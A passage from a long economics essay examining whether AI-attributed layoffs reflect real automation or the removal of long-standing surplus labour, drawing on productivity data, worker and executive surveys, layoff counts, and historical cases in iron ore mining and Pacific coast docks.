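This correction accounts for some effects of labour hoarding but not for old waste. Fernald uses only swings in the working week that last between six months and eight years. If twenty people have spent the past twenty years doing nothing useful for 40 hours a week, the average week is still 40 hours after they leave. The whole productivity gain from their leaving stays in the adjusted figure, mixed with any gain from new technology. The adjustment is more useful when the remaining staff work longer hours to cover for colleagues who were needed, because it then removes some of the apparent gain, at least at first.

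### How long the growth can last

After shedding its surplus workers, the overstaffed firm goes from 10 units per worker to 12.5 and stays there. The automating firm also reaches 12.5, but if AI later takes over the work of another twenty people, the remaining 60 workers make 1,000 units, or 16.7 each. If twenty more go, output per worker rises to 25. The difference takes longer to appear in national data, because firms shed surplus workers at different times and their one-off gains can add up to what looks like a decade of steady growth.

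Andreessen's figures of 25, 50 and 75 per cent, reported by Angelo, imply how big the gains would be. If companies employ 125 people to do the work of 100, clearing the surplus over ten years raises output per worker by about 2.3 per cent a year, on top of growth from other causes, as calculated earlier. If instead 25 in every 100 employees are surplus, 75 people can do the work of 100, so output per worker rises by a third over the ten years, or 2.9 per cent a year.

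He was talking about large companies. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business 2026* (2026) puts 45.9 per cent of American private-sector workers in firms with fewer than 500 employees, which leaves 54.1 per cent in larger ones. If the larger firms have 125 people for the work of 100, a fifth of their staff are surplus, or about 11 in every 100 private-sector workers. Removing them would raise output per worker across the private sector by 12 per cent, or 1.2 per cent a year. Lowering the threshold for a large firm to 250 employees would make little difference, because firms below that size have slightly less than half of private employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Small firms accounted for half of net job creation* (2026).

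The table gives the extra growth in output per worker, in per cent a year for ten years, on each reading.

| Andreessen's figure | Surplus compared with the staff needed, all firms | Surplus compared with the staff needed, large firms only | Surplus as a share of all staff, all firms | Surplus as a share of all staff, large firms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
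| 50 per cent | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 75 per cent | 5.8 | 2.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 |

Most of these numbers are very large by historical standards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* divides the years from 1948 to 2018 into six periods, and output per hour grew fastest from 1997 to 2005, at 3.3 per cent a year. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 1.5 per cent a year for the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. If other causes kept productivity growing at 1.5 per cent a year, an extra 5.8 percentage points would bring growth to 7.3 per cent, more than twice the 1997 to 2005 rate. The smallest number in the table would bring growth to 2.7 per cent, which the United States has reached before.

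Since the end of 2019 output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, 0.8 points faster than in the previous cycle. Over almost seven years the extra growth adds up to about 5 per cent, roughly what the country would gain by shedding five unneeded workers in every hundred. Even if all the extra growth came from cutting unneeded jobs, employers would have removed only about half of the smallest surplus that fits Andreessen's figures, unless growth from other causes weakened at the same time. The surplus could still exist, because a useless job that nobody removes has no effect on growth.

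AI's contribution may also take years to appear in productivity data. Suppose a firm's 100 workers each make ten units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around AI for a year. The other 90 make 900 units. Statisticians do not usually count a redesigned process as output, as they would a new office building, so measured output per worker falls from ten to nine. Later the improved process helps to make goods but is not counted among the firm's inputs, so measured productivity is too high. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), reports that he and two colleagues found the period of understatement could last well over a decade for earlier technologies. Slow productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is having no effect, whereas dismissing people who had nothing to do raises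 output per worker at once.

### Comparing periods and industries

Productivity can rise because output grows faster or because hours worked grow more slowly or fall. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck of the Washington think tank CSIS, uses this distinction to compare past episodes. During the internet boom, between 1995 and 2000, American output grew by about 5 per cent a year, compared with a norm of 3 per cent. After the 2009 financial crisis, productivity rose mainly because hours fell faster than output.

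Among the four firms, only the reorganising one raises its output. National figures blur this distinction, because people who lose one job usually find another. If the twenty workers who leave the overstaffed firm go to other employers and make the equivalent of five units each, the country has 100 people making 1,100 units, or 11 each, the same as the reorganising firm.

Luck also compares industries by how far employers kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. He then uses six measures of *AI exposure*, meaning how many of an industry's tasks AI can do or is being used for. One draws on about two million conversations with Claude.

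If firms were letting go of hoarded workers after 2022, growth in hours should have slowed most in the industries that had hoarded most. If AI was replacing people, it should have slowed most in the industries most exposed to AI. If firms had dismissed people in the pandemic and then rehired them, hours should have rebounded. Luck also put hoarding and exposure into the same regression to estimate how much each matters when the other is held constant. He found that hoarding predicted the slowdown and that no measure of AI exposure did.

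Andreessen's explanation requires both surplus workers and AI as a pretext for cutting them, and a regression that includes the two only as separate terms can miss their combined effect. Sorting industries into groups would be a better test, because the three explanations predict different patterns of job cuts.

| Explanation | Large surplus, little AI | Large surplus, much AI | No surplus, much AI |
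|---|---|---|---|
| Firms release hoarded workers, whatever AI does | Cuts | Cuts | No cuts |
| AI exposes a surplus, or gives an excuse for removing it | No cuts | Cuts | No cuts |
| AI replaces useful workers | No cuts | Cuts | Cuts |

Under every explanation, industries with a large surplus of workers and high exposure to AI cut jobs, so cuts there cannot show which explanation is right. Such industries may be common. Brookings warns that the occupations most exposed to AI may also be the ones in which employers hired too many people during the pandemic. Measures of exposure also conflict, with several clerical occupations ranking high on what AI could do but low on how much their workers use it. The surplus is also hard to measure. Luck's measure covers workers whom firms kept through 2020 and 2021, so it would not identify a post that nobody had needed since 2005.

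When there are few sectors to compare, a single one can change the result. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to American productivity growth with the share of its firms using AI. Sectors that used more AI tended to do better, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail, which uses little AI, had a large jump in productivity. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson admits there is no good statistical reason to do so.

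### Where the output figures mislead

All these tests need a reliable measure of output, and much office work doesn't have one. Official estimates of government and nonprofit output are based mainly on staff pay. If a city office with 100 employees dismisses 20 who did nothing, its pay bill falls by a fifth, its measured output falls with it, and its measured productivity stays the same. For this reason, the Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes governments and nonprofits from its business productivity figures, so cutting government waste would not change the headline number.

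Private services have a similar problem. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort their estimates. Suppose the automating firm is a law firm that still drafts 1,000 contracts but now charges 20 per cent less for each. If the statisticians miss the price cut, they record the equivalent of 800 contracts from 80 people, or ten each, and the entire gain from AI disappears from the data.

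Harm from a cut can also come late. The hasty firm might keep making 1,000 units for two years and drop to 900 only in the third, when experienced people retire and nobody has trained their successors. For those two years its record would be identical to the overstaffed firm's. Anyone who judges cuts by the next few quarters will mistake some damaging ones for the removal of waste.

Firms also choose when to cut staff, and they often do it when sales are falling. If demand drops by a tenth in the year that the overstaffed firm dismisses its twenty unneeded workers, it makes 900 units with 80 people, exactly the same as the hasty firm. Only a comparison with a rival that kept its staff would show that the cut was harmless, because the rival's output would have fallen by a tenth too. The bias can also run the other way, because managers who are sure they can spare people are the most likely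 to dismiss them. Output therefore holds up better after the cuts firms choose to make than it would if every firm made the same cut. Better evidence comes from changes that affect a whole industry at once, such as a law that abolishes a minimum crew size, because their timing doesn't depend on any one firm's sales or confidence.

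## What workers and employers say about unneeded jobs

Output figures cannot show whether AI has replaced a worker or nobody needed that worker, but workers and the managers who cut their jobs may know. Graeber thought workers were the best judges of whether their own jobs were pointless, and he took his best-known number from an opinion poll.

In August 2015 YouGov, a polling company, asked working adults in Britain whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world. Thirty-seven per cent said it was not, 50 per cent said it was and 13 per cent were unsure. Graeber supposed that 37 per cent of the remaining jobs existed only to support the pointless ones, and concluded that more than half of all work was useless. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, object that this contradicts his own rule that workers are the best judges of their jobs. If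 people in the supporting jobs think their work is pointless, the 37 per cent already includes them. If they think it is useful, Graeber is overruling them.

Other researchers have tested the idea on other surveys, also from 2015. Dur and van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs*, used an international survey of attitudes to work. Soffia and her colleagues used a survey of working conditions in the European Union. The sociologist Simon Walo used an American survey for a study described in the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. Offices in 2015 had no AI that could write a report, so any uselessness these workers noticed came before such AI.

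| Study | Who answered | What they judged | Share who felt useless | Who felt it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Working adults in Britain | Whether their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% | Men (42%, against 32% of women) |
| Dur and van Lent | More than 27,000 workers in 37 countries | "My job is useful to society" | 8% disagreed, and 17% neither agreed nor disagreed | Sales, marketing and finance staff, machine operators, assemblers and labourers (about 14% or more) |
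| Soffia and colleagues | 29,784 employees in 28 EU countries | How often they have "the feeling of doing useful work" | 4.8% rarely or never | Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport (15.2%) |
| Walo, at the University of Zurich | 1,811 working Americans | How often they feel they do useful work and have a positive impact on community and society | 19% never or rarely | Transport workers (31.7%) |

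### Why the answers conflict

Much of the conflict comes from the wording of the questions. In Britain, 37 per cent of workers told YouGov that their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, but in the same year only 10 per cent told the international survey that their job was not useful to society. In the European survey, 5.6 per cent of employees in Britain and Ireland rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. Plumbers may be sure their work is useful to customers but hesitate to say it contributes to the world. The same people also answer differently when the question changes. The European survey also asked whether people doubted the importance of their work, and on that measure another researcher, Fabian Dekker, classed 9 per cent of British jobs as pointless.

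The results also depend on which answers a survey offers and how researchers group them. YouGov asked for a yes or a no, while the other surveys offered middle answers. Dur and van Lent kept the 17 per cent who neither agreed nor disagreed separate from the 8 per cent who thought their jobs useless. Goldberg, in the New York Times article *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?*, added the two together and reported that a quarter of workers in rich countries see their jobs as potentially pointless. Soffia and her colleagues counted anyone who "sometimes" felt useful as having a useful job. Somebody who wastes half of every week might well answer "sometimes", so the researchers' figure of 4.8 per cent could miss a lot of wasted hours.

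The American figures are closer together. Splinter's *Nearly a quarter of all Americans say their jobs are meaningless* reports that 24 per cent of the 480 Americans who answered YouGov's question said their jobs made no meaningful contribution. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be four points higher or lower, so it does not differ much from Walo's 19 per cent. Walo's respondents judged their impact on society as well as the usefulness of their work, which is a stricter test than the European question. They also answered online, whereas interviewers visited the Europeans at home, and people may be less willing to tell a visitor that their job is useless.

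The studies also seem to disagree about which jobs feel useless. Graeber expected to find them among managers, administrators and people in finance, not cleaners or refuse collectors. In the European data, 8.1 per cent of cleaners and 9.7 per cent of refuse workers rarely or never felt useful, compared with 1.9 per cent of business and administration professionals. Walo's unadjusted figures, as reported by Dolan (2023) in *New research validates “bullshit jobs” theory*, range from 4.6 per cent in education to 31.7 per cent in transport.

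But when Walo compared workers whose jobs were equally routine, gave them equal freedom and had equally good managers, people in sales and in business and finance were more than twice as likely as others to think their jobs useless. Managers were 1.9 times as likely and office assistants 1.6 times. Trueman (2023), in *Many people feel they work in pointless, meaningless jobs, research confirms*, notes that law was the only one of Graeber's suspect occupations for which Walo found no statistically significant difference.

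Both results can be right. Suppose that 20 per cent of warehouse workers and 30 per cent of sales staff with dull, closely supervised work feel useless, compared with 5 and 10 per cent of those with varied work. If 80 per cent of warehouse workers but only 10 per cent of sales staff have dull work, then 17 per cent of all warehouse workers and 12 per cent of all sales staff feel useless. Warehouse workers feel useless more often overall, even though sales staff do so more often when the two groups' work is equally dull or varied. The overall share for sales staff understates their doubt about the work itself because their conditions are better.

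Walo's comparison more directly addresses whether the work is needed, because it sets aside the effect of a bad boss. But it may set aside too much, since people in jobs that nobody needs are likely to have few decisions to make and a manager who takes no interest.

Neither of the surveys with several rounds supports Graeber's other belief, that useless jobs were multiplying. The European share fell from 7.2 per cent in 2005 to 4.8 per cent in 2015. In the international survey it was 12 per cent in 1989, 10 per cent in both 1997 and 2005, and 8 per cent in 2015. These figures come from Dur and van Lent's *Corrigendum* (2019), published after another economist found an error in their code. YouGov's British figure was also slightly lower when it repeated its question nine years later. In its 2024 poll of 5,889 workers, 33 per cent said their job made no meaningful contribution. The share was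 53 per cent in both retail and financial services and 50 per cent in hospitality, so waiters and shop assistants, whose work Graeber considered plainly useful, were about as doubtful as bankers.

### Feeling useless and being unneeded

The surveys asked workers whether their jobs benefited the world or society, or whether they felt useful, but not whether their employer would lose output without them. A worker can feel useless while doing work the employer needs. About one in seven labourers in the European survey rarely or never felt useful, but a building site cannot operate without labourers. Dur and van Lent mention Karl Marx's explanation that splitting work into small, specialised parts can make useful work look pointless to the person doing it. Sales staff, like the phone companies' rival teams, may see no benefit to society in work that their employer needs.

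Soffia and her colleagues suspect that bad management is often behind people's feeling that their work is useless. They measured how closely the feeling was linked to various features of a job, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The strongest links were with having a boss who doesn't show respect and being unable to use one's own ideas (both 0.32). Being short of time was in the next group (0.29), though an office where everyone is short of time is probably understaffed. The survey cannot show whether the bad management or the feeling came first, because unhappy people may take a gloomier view of both their work and their boss.

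The surveys can also miss waste. The three analysts who share one person's work can all truthfully say that it is useful. Andreessen's complaint is about this kind of overstaffing, so the share of workers who feel useless is not evidence for or against it. The analyst whose report no manager has opened for a year may also feel useful, because nobody has said that it goes unread.

Workers sometimes know that their work is unneeded. Brad Wang, a software engineer whom Goldberg interviewed, spent 15 months at Google on a project that senior managers kept going although they knew it would never launch. Wang thought the work served only to help his bosses get promoted. If he is right, Google could have stopped the project without losing anything it could sell. AI could have written the code in less time, but the bosses would still have wanted a project. Wang expects engineers who can automate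 pointless work to find more inventive ways to seek promotion.

Kelly Eden, a magazine writer, earned extra money by drafting emails for the owner of a chocolate company at 50 cents a word, until the owner switched to ChatGPT. Routine work like this overlaps with the jobs that Graeber thought pointless, but the owner still wanted the emails, so AI took over work that somebody needed. Eden's case differs from Wang's in this respect, though a survey that asked them whether their work contributed to society might have recorded the same answer from both.

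Workers are unlikely to eliminate useless jobs by quitting. Half of the people in the international survey who said their job was useless to society also said that having a useful one was not important to them. In YouGov's 2015 poll, 53 per cent of those with "meaningless" jobs thought they were unlikely to change jobs in the next year.

If everyone who feels useless really were unneeded, and everyone else were needed, the surveys would imply very different gains in productivity. Removing the 4.8 per cent of workers identified by one questionnaire would raise output per worker by 5 per cent, or half a per cent a year over a decade. Removing the 37 per cent identified by another would raise it by 59 per cent, or 4.7 per cent a year. The first gain would be hard to detect, and the second would be larger than any the United States has had over a decade. Dur and van Lent say they cannot tell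 whether a substantial amount of work is wasted, because they measured only what workers believe.

### What executives expect from AI

Executives can see the whole payroll and know which cuts they plan to make. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper of February 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues reported a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 90 per cent believed that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies, according to Fortune. On average, they expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, according to a Financial Times analysis republished by The Irish Times (2026). At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would lose seven, which it could usually manage by not replacing people who leave.

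The executives also expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent and productivity by 1.4 per cent over the three years, so roughly half of the productivity gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs, but the executives made them before the more capable models of 2026 came out. A few companies may also expect much deeper job cuts than the average.

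The answers are weaker evidence about Andreessen's claim. A chief executive might dismiss a fifth of the staff, knowing they were surplus, and tell investors that AI made it possible. The same person could truthfully tell an economist, in confidence, that AI had changed neither headcount nor productivity. The survey does count against the idea that installing AI has already led many companies to discover and remove useless jobs, because executives would probably have credited AI with the resulting productivity gain.

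Companies can also cut jobs because of what they hope AI will do. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives around the world in December 2025 and reported the results in Harvard Business Review. About 60 per cent said their organisations had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, most by a low to moderate amount. Another 29 per cent said they were hiring fewer people than usual for the same reason. Only 2 per cent said they had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

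These figures may be consistent with the 0.7 per cent in the working paper, because a company that cuts one job in a hundred counts as a yes in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey but adds very little to an average. The surveys also drew on different companies.

A company that cuts jobs early may lose output, like the hasty firm in the earlier example, or it may find that it never needed those workers. Neither survey followed the companies to see which happened.

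### How Challenger counts cuts attributed to AI

The most widely quoted count of AI job losses comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, usually at their former employer's expense. Each month it counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 and 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 of the year's, or about a fifth, according to *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) in the trade magazine Human Resources Director. Since 2023, they have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts.

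The year's figure is up 160 per cent on the first eleven months of 2025, and AI's share of all announced cuts has risen from about 5 to 21 per cent. The share rose partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 41 per cent fewer cuts in total than a year earlier, and more than half of that fall came from government, where cuts were exceptionally high in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12 per cent.

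The monthly figures vary widely because a few large employers can dominate them. Employers blamed AI for only 1,265 cuts in October, a sixteenth of the November number. In November Procter & Gamble said it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and named AI as one of the reasons. The insurer Allstate also named AI as one factor in its cuts. Challenger counts cuts when employers announce them, not when people leave, so a four-year plan can raise a single month's figure, and some of the cuts counted never happen.

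The count also leaves out jobs that companies never fill. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI lets people do a little more, so companies have managed with less hiring than usual. Simon did not find the big layoff announcements credible. If Simon is right, the count includes many cuts that AI did not cause and omits much of AI's effect on hiring.

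### What companies mean when they blame AI

A company that cuts jobs "because of AI" can mean several things, and it does not have to say which. One is that AI now does the work. Salesforce, which sells business software, cut 4,000 customer support jobs in September 2025. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thinks that AI is already taking work from customer service staff. She sees boards ordering managers to automate large parts of customer service departments, which the boards regard mainly as a cost.

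It may also mean that the company needs money to spend on AI. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 jobs would help pay for further investment in AI. That explanation does not imply that the 1,600 people were idle or that AI could do their work. Meta cut 1,000 jobs from its virtual-reality division in January as it moved money towards AI devices. Those workers may have been fully occupied on a product that Meta no longer wanted to pay for.

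Workers and employers can explain the same layoff differently. Lindsay, a strategist who lost her job at Oracle along with 21,000 others, had heard that the cuts were due to higher spending on AI. She told the Financial Times that Oracle had pressed staff to use AI tools, and that she believed they were training their own replacement. Oracle's reason implies that it spent her salary on computing power instead, and hers that AI was taking over her work, but neither would mean that the job had been wasted labour.

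Finally, a company may attribute an ordinary cut to AI to look forward-looking, a practice called AI washing. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and that AI was also displacing some workers. OpenAI suffers if the public blames its products for unemployment, so Altman has an interest in making the first claim, and the second is somewhat more convincing because it goes against that interest.

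Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, believes that many companies announce cuts to impress investors. If so, the tactic often fails. The Financial Times found that fewer than half of AI-related job cuts in the past year lifted the company's share price the next day. Over 30 trading days, companies that cited AI did almost 10 per cent worse than the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index. Some of that gap may be because many of them were software companies whose shares had already fallen as investors feared competition from AI. Executives may still have hoped for a better reaction, like the one Block received.

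Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on the legally required notice of a mass layoff if automation or other new technology was a reason. By early 2026, according to Bloomberg, about 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, though some had talked publicly about doing more with AI. This does not prove that AI replaced nobody, because a company gains nothing from ticking the box and may fear attention from politicians or unions. A company could also truthfully leave it blank if it cut jobs to pay for data centres or in the hope of later savings.

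### Do the economists' doubts settle the matter?

Several research groups see little sign that AI has caused many layoffs. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, called the evidence "patchy" in January 2026. It argued that productivity growth should have sped up if companies were automating large numbers of jobs. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found that layoffs in the American information sector had risen since December 2025 but could not link them directly to AI. Occupations more exposed to AI looked much like others in wages, hiring and job growth. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the data did not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

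Oxford Economics' argument applies to jobs that AI shows were already unneeded as much as to jobs that AI makes unneeded, since cutting either kind raises output per worker. If productivity growth has not sped up, companies are not cutting already useless jobs on a large scale either, whether or not they blame AI.

The labour-market data give these economists good grounds for doubting a wave of AI unemployment, but they have not shown that particular companies are wrong about particular jobs. The United States has about 160 million jobs, and employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026, which is fewer than one job in a thousand. Even if AI had caused every one of those cuts, the national figures would barely have moved.

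A more useful check is whether a company can name the work AI has taken over. Magrini says many AI projects fail because companies start by asking what they could automate rather than which business problem they want to solve. If a company announces 5,000 job cuts but cannot say what those people did or which system now does that work, its plan is hard to tell from ordinary cost cutting.

### Layoffs, morale and the pressure to report success

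To look beyond what companies say, Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, and colleagues collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. They also collected thousands of financial reports and millions of employee reviews from the website Glassdoor. Ma reports in Fortune that companies announced more AI-related job cuts as they announced more AI investment. Some dismissed people before investing, to free up the money. Share prices hardly moved on average after the layoff announcements.

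That reaction doesn't fit easily with Andreessen's argument. If a company can cut a quarter of its staff without losing output, the savings should increase its profits and raise its share price. Investors may have already expected the cuts, taken them as a sign of falling sales, or doubted that the workers were unneeded.

Ma's team also found that employees wrote about AI much more negatively than about their jobs in general, and that companies whose staff felt better about AI tended to be more productive. Managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link with productivity. Ma concludes that layoffs make the remaining staff fear AI and therefore use it badly, so companies that cut jobs to pay for AI defeat their own purpose.

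The evidence fits that account, but it also fits others. Employees at a failing company may be gloomy about everything, including AI. Staff may like AI where it works well, so that productivity improves morale, not the other way round. People who post reviews of their employer are also self-selected. To show that layoffs caused the poor results, Ma would need data on companies that cut jobs for reasons unrelated to their performance.

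Workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to exaggerate what AI does for them. Diana Enriquez, a sociologist, interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months from the spring of 2025. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) reports that some had written a clean draft themselves and pretended that an AI tool had produced it, when the tool had not given them one usable version. Their superiors tracked how often teams used AI and expected enthusiasm. Several managers felt obliged to post about their exciting AI projects on LinkedIn. Fifty interviews cannot show how common this is, and Enriquez does not say how many of the 50 had pretended.

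Even if it is uncommon, pretending that AI did the work can mislead a company about which jobs it needs. An executive who believes that AI wrote a draft may decide that the manager who actually wrote it is surplus and dismiss them. Reports that exaggerate AI's success should also make executives too optimistic, which makes it more striking that about 90 per cent of them saw no gain in productivity. But employers can also underestimate the gains from AI, because some employees have secretly automated their own work and kept the benefit for themselves.

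### What nobody inside the company can observe

When a company says it cut a job because of AI, it is claiming that it would have kept the job without AI. Executives know their own plans, so their forecasts of hiring and layoffs deserve some weight. But few of them have watched a similar department carry on without the tools, so they can be sincere and still wrong about whether AI made the difference. The reason they give publicly may also differ from their private one. Challenger's count is a good record of the reasons employers give, and the growth of its AI category shows that employers now cite AI more often.

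Workers often know things that executives do not, such as whether anyone replies to a weekly report or whether a project will ever launch. Their testimony is strongest on work that serves no one, and surveys would capture more of it by asking what would go wrong if the respondent stopped working for a month. Many would answer that colleagues would cover for them. That could mean that the team has too many people, or that the colleagues would work late to hide the gap. An employer can find out only by letting people go and watching what happens to the work over the following years. Whole industries have done this when competition, new equipment or a change in work rules forced them to manage with fewer people.

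## Five industries that shed workers: iron ore, docks, railways, telephone exchanges and banks

Iron ore mines, docks, railways, telephone exchanges and banks all employed people who were expected to become surplus. The records go back far enough to show what happened when the jobs disappeared and, in some cases, whether the work was needed before the new technology arrived. Economists keep studying these industries because the changes were so large, which makes the industries a poor guide to how common waste is. Most of the evidence is American, with some from Canada and Australia.

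### Iron ore: waste that competition exposed

For nearly a century, the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes, most of them in Minnesota, faced no outside competition in supplying the region's steelmakers. Their agreements with the steelworkers' union barred machine operators from making repairs, so an operator had to wait for a mechanic to replace a fuse or tighten a bolt. Repair workers were divided into nearly 30 categories, and a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could have done. Repair staff made up about half the workforce at many mines, and Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, argues that a large share of them were not needed.

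Distance had protected these arrangements. A Brazilian exporter would send ore to Chicago only if the price there exceeded the European price by more than the extra freight. In 1994, the year for which Schmitz has the best figures, Brazilian pellets sold for $38.03 a ton delivered to Europe. Freight cost $6.50 a ton to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago, a difference of $17.85, so local mines could charge up to $55.88 before the Brazilians gained by selling in Chicago instead. When steel production collapsed in Europe and America between 1979 and 1982, the European price fell, and so did the most that local mines could charge. In Chicago, Brazilian ore went from over 20 per cent more expensive than local ore to over 20 per cent cheaper.

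Owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and temporarily closed the rest while they considered shutting them for good. Miners and managers then loosened the rules, partly through new contracts and partly by informal agreement. Output per hour in Minnesota's pellet mines had shown little trend in the 1970s, but by 1987 it was more than double its 1980 level. At Minntac, the state's largest mine, employment fell by half while output returned to its level before the crisis. Repair workers' share of all hours fell from just over half to a little over a quarter. In round numbers, a mine with 100 workers, 52 of them on repairs, became one with 50 workers, 14 of them on repairs, so repair jobs made up about three quarters of the loss.

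Miners bore much of the burden of the recovery, as those with the least seniority lost their jobs and those who stayed took pay cuts. In Canada, where the mines went through the same crisis, hours worked fell by 45 per cent and output by only 8 per cent. Real wages there ended about 25 per cent below their earlier trend, according to *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013).

Schmitz's case depends on ruling out other explanations. Closing the worst mines would have raised average productivity without any mine improving. He split Minnesota's productivity growth into gains within mines, shifts of work between mines, and closures. Gains within mines always accounted for at least 73 per cent of the growth, and closures for no more than 7 per cent. The mines also didn't improve by working only their best deposits, because by the late 1980s most of the survivors produced at least as much as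 in 1980.

New equipment is the rival explanation that matters most for the argument about AI. Iron ore mines made small improvements, such as computerised truck dispatch, but investment relative to output was at a record low. The American steel industry adopted far more new technology in those years, yet its output per hour rose by 63 per cent between 1980 and 1988, against 103 per cent in iron ore. The workforce did not become much more skilled either. Hours worked in Canadian iron ore mining fell by 46 per cent between 1981 and 1990, and by 43 per cent after adjusting for workers' age and education.

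Canadian output per hour was 78 per cent higher in 1988 than in 1981. In the growth accounts, more materials per hour account for a factor of 1.10 and more capital per hour for 1.11, which leaves 1.46 for total factor productivity (1.10 × 1.11 × 1.46 ≈ 1.78). Someone who saw only these figures might easily have attributed the 46 per cent gain to new technology.

Two mines also provide direct evidence about the rules. Minntac estimated that it could do without two repair workers for every five operators it allowed to look after their own machines. It had reason to understate the number, because it was negotiating with the union over job losses at the time. The Reserve mine closed in the crisis and reopened in 1990 without a union. Its output per hour was soon about four times its 1980 level, while the other mines reached three times theirs or less.

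The Australian mine Robe River comes closest to an experiment, because new owners abruptly abolished its restrictive practices in July 1986, when it faced no crisis. Output rose by about 75 per cent in five years and output per hour tripled. The managers reported that the existing equipment could now produce as much as they needed, so they put off moving to a new site.

Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez (2002), in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, make the same point by comparing iron ore producers in the Atlantic and Pacific markets. Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. Because ore is expensive to ship relative to its value, the pressure fell mainly on producers who sold to Atlantic steelmakers. Most of them doubled their labour productivity, while Pacific producers gained little. A new mining technique would probably have spread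 to both markets, so competitive pressure is the likelier explanation.

The waste therefore existed before any new machines arrived, but its size is easy to overstate. Part of the gain came from harder work. An analyst of the industry, describing later cuts at one Minnesota mine, said that managers were "simply expecting more from the people who were left". Mines also postponed maintenance and stopped clearing new ground during the crisis, which raises output per hour but can continue for only a few years. Partly for this reason, Schmitz looks at the end of the decade and into the 1990s, when the gains were still there.

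He finds it harder to explain why nobody had changed the rules earlier. Workers might value an easy shift, but the rules also left expensive machinery idle, which benefited nobody. He suggests that the groups involved could not agree on how to divide the savings, or did not trust one another to keep a bargain. Greenwood and Weiss model a firm and a union that share monopoly profits, and reproduce most of the Canadian figures. But the model does this only if workers' effort rises fivefold, and they concede that the units of effort may have no meaning.

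### Docks: a union that sold its rules

Dock employers on America's Pacific coast had similar complaints in the 1950s. Longshoremen, as Americans call dockers, loaded most cargo by hand, and after the strikes of the 1930s their union had won control over how they did it. A gang had eight men in the ship's hold, and by custom four often rested while the other four worked. A sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. If a lorry brought goods already stacked on pallets, longshoremen might have to unstack them on the dock and stack them again before loading.

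Harry Bridges, who led the union, concluded that it could not hold off machinery for ever and should give up its work rules while employers would still pay for them. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, employers promised about $29 million over five and a half years in return for the right to reduce gangs, lift heavier loads and bring in machines. The money paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and employers agreed not to lay off fully registered men. Casual workers had no such protection and bore more of the risk.

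Output per hour rose quickly in the next few years. The economist Paul Hartman, who studied the agreement's early years, attributed much of the rise to dropping the old rules and handling cargo in larger loads. Containers cannot explain much of it, because they carried only a small share of the coast's general cargo until the late 1960s. Trade was growing too, so the men who stayed had plenty of work. Some of them complained that the employers' gains were coming from the men's muscles and not from the promised machines.

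Halving a gang in which half the men are resting can leave output unchanged, but those posts may not all be wasted labour, since nobody can carry heavy sacks in a ship's hold for eight hours without a break. Employers were willing to pay $29 million, which suggests that they expected to save a good deal more, partly from changes to the rules and partly from machines they had not yet bought.

With containers, a crane could lift in one go what a gang had spent hours stowing, and workers at factories and inland warehouses packed the boxes. Longshoremen who had done useful work in 1960 had less of it by 1970, whether or not their work rules were sensible. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) note in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the change also needed new ships, new ports and more skilled workers. In 1971 Pacific longshoremen struck for more than four months, partly over who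 should pack the containers. In New York, employers won smaller gangs in the mid-1960s by guaranteeing registered dockers a yearly income, and then spent years paying some of them who had no ship to work.

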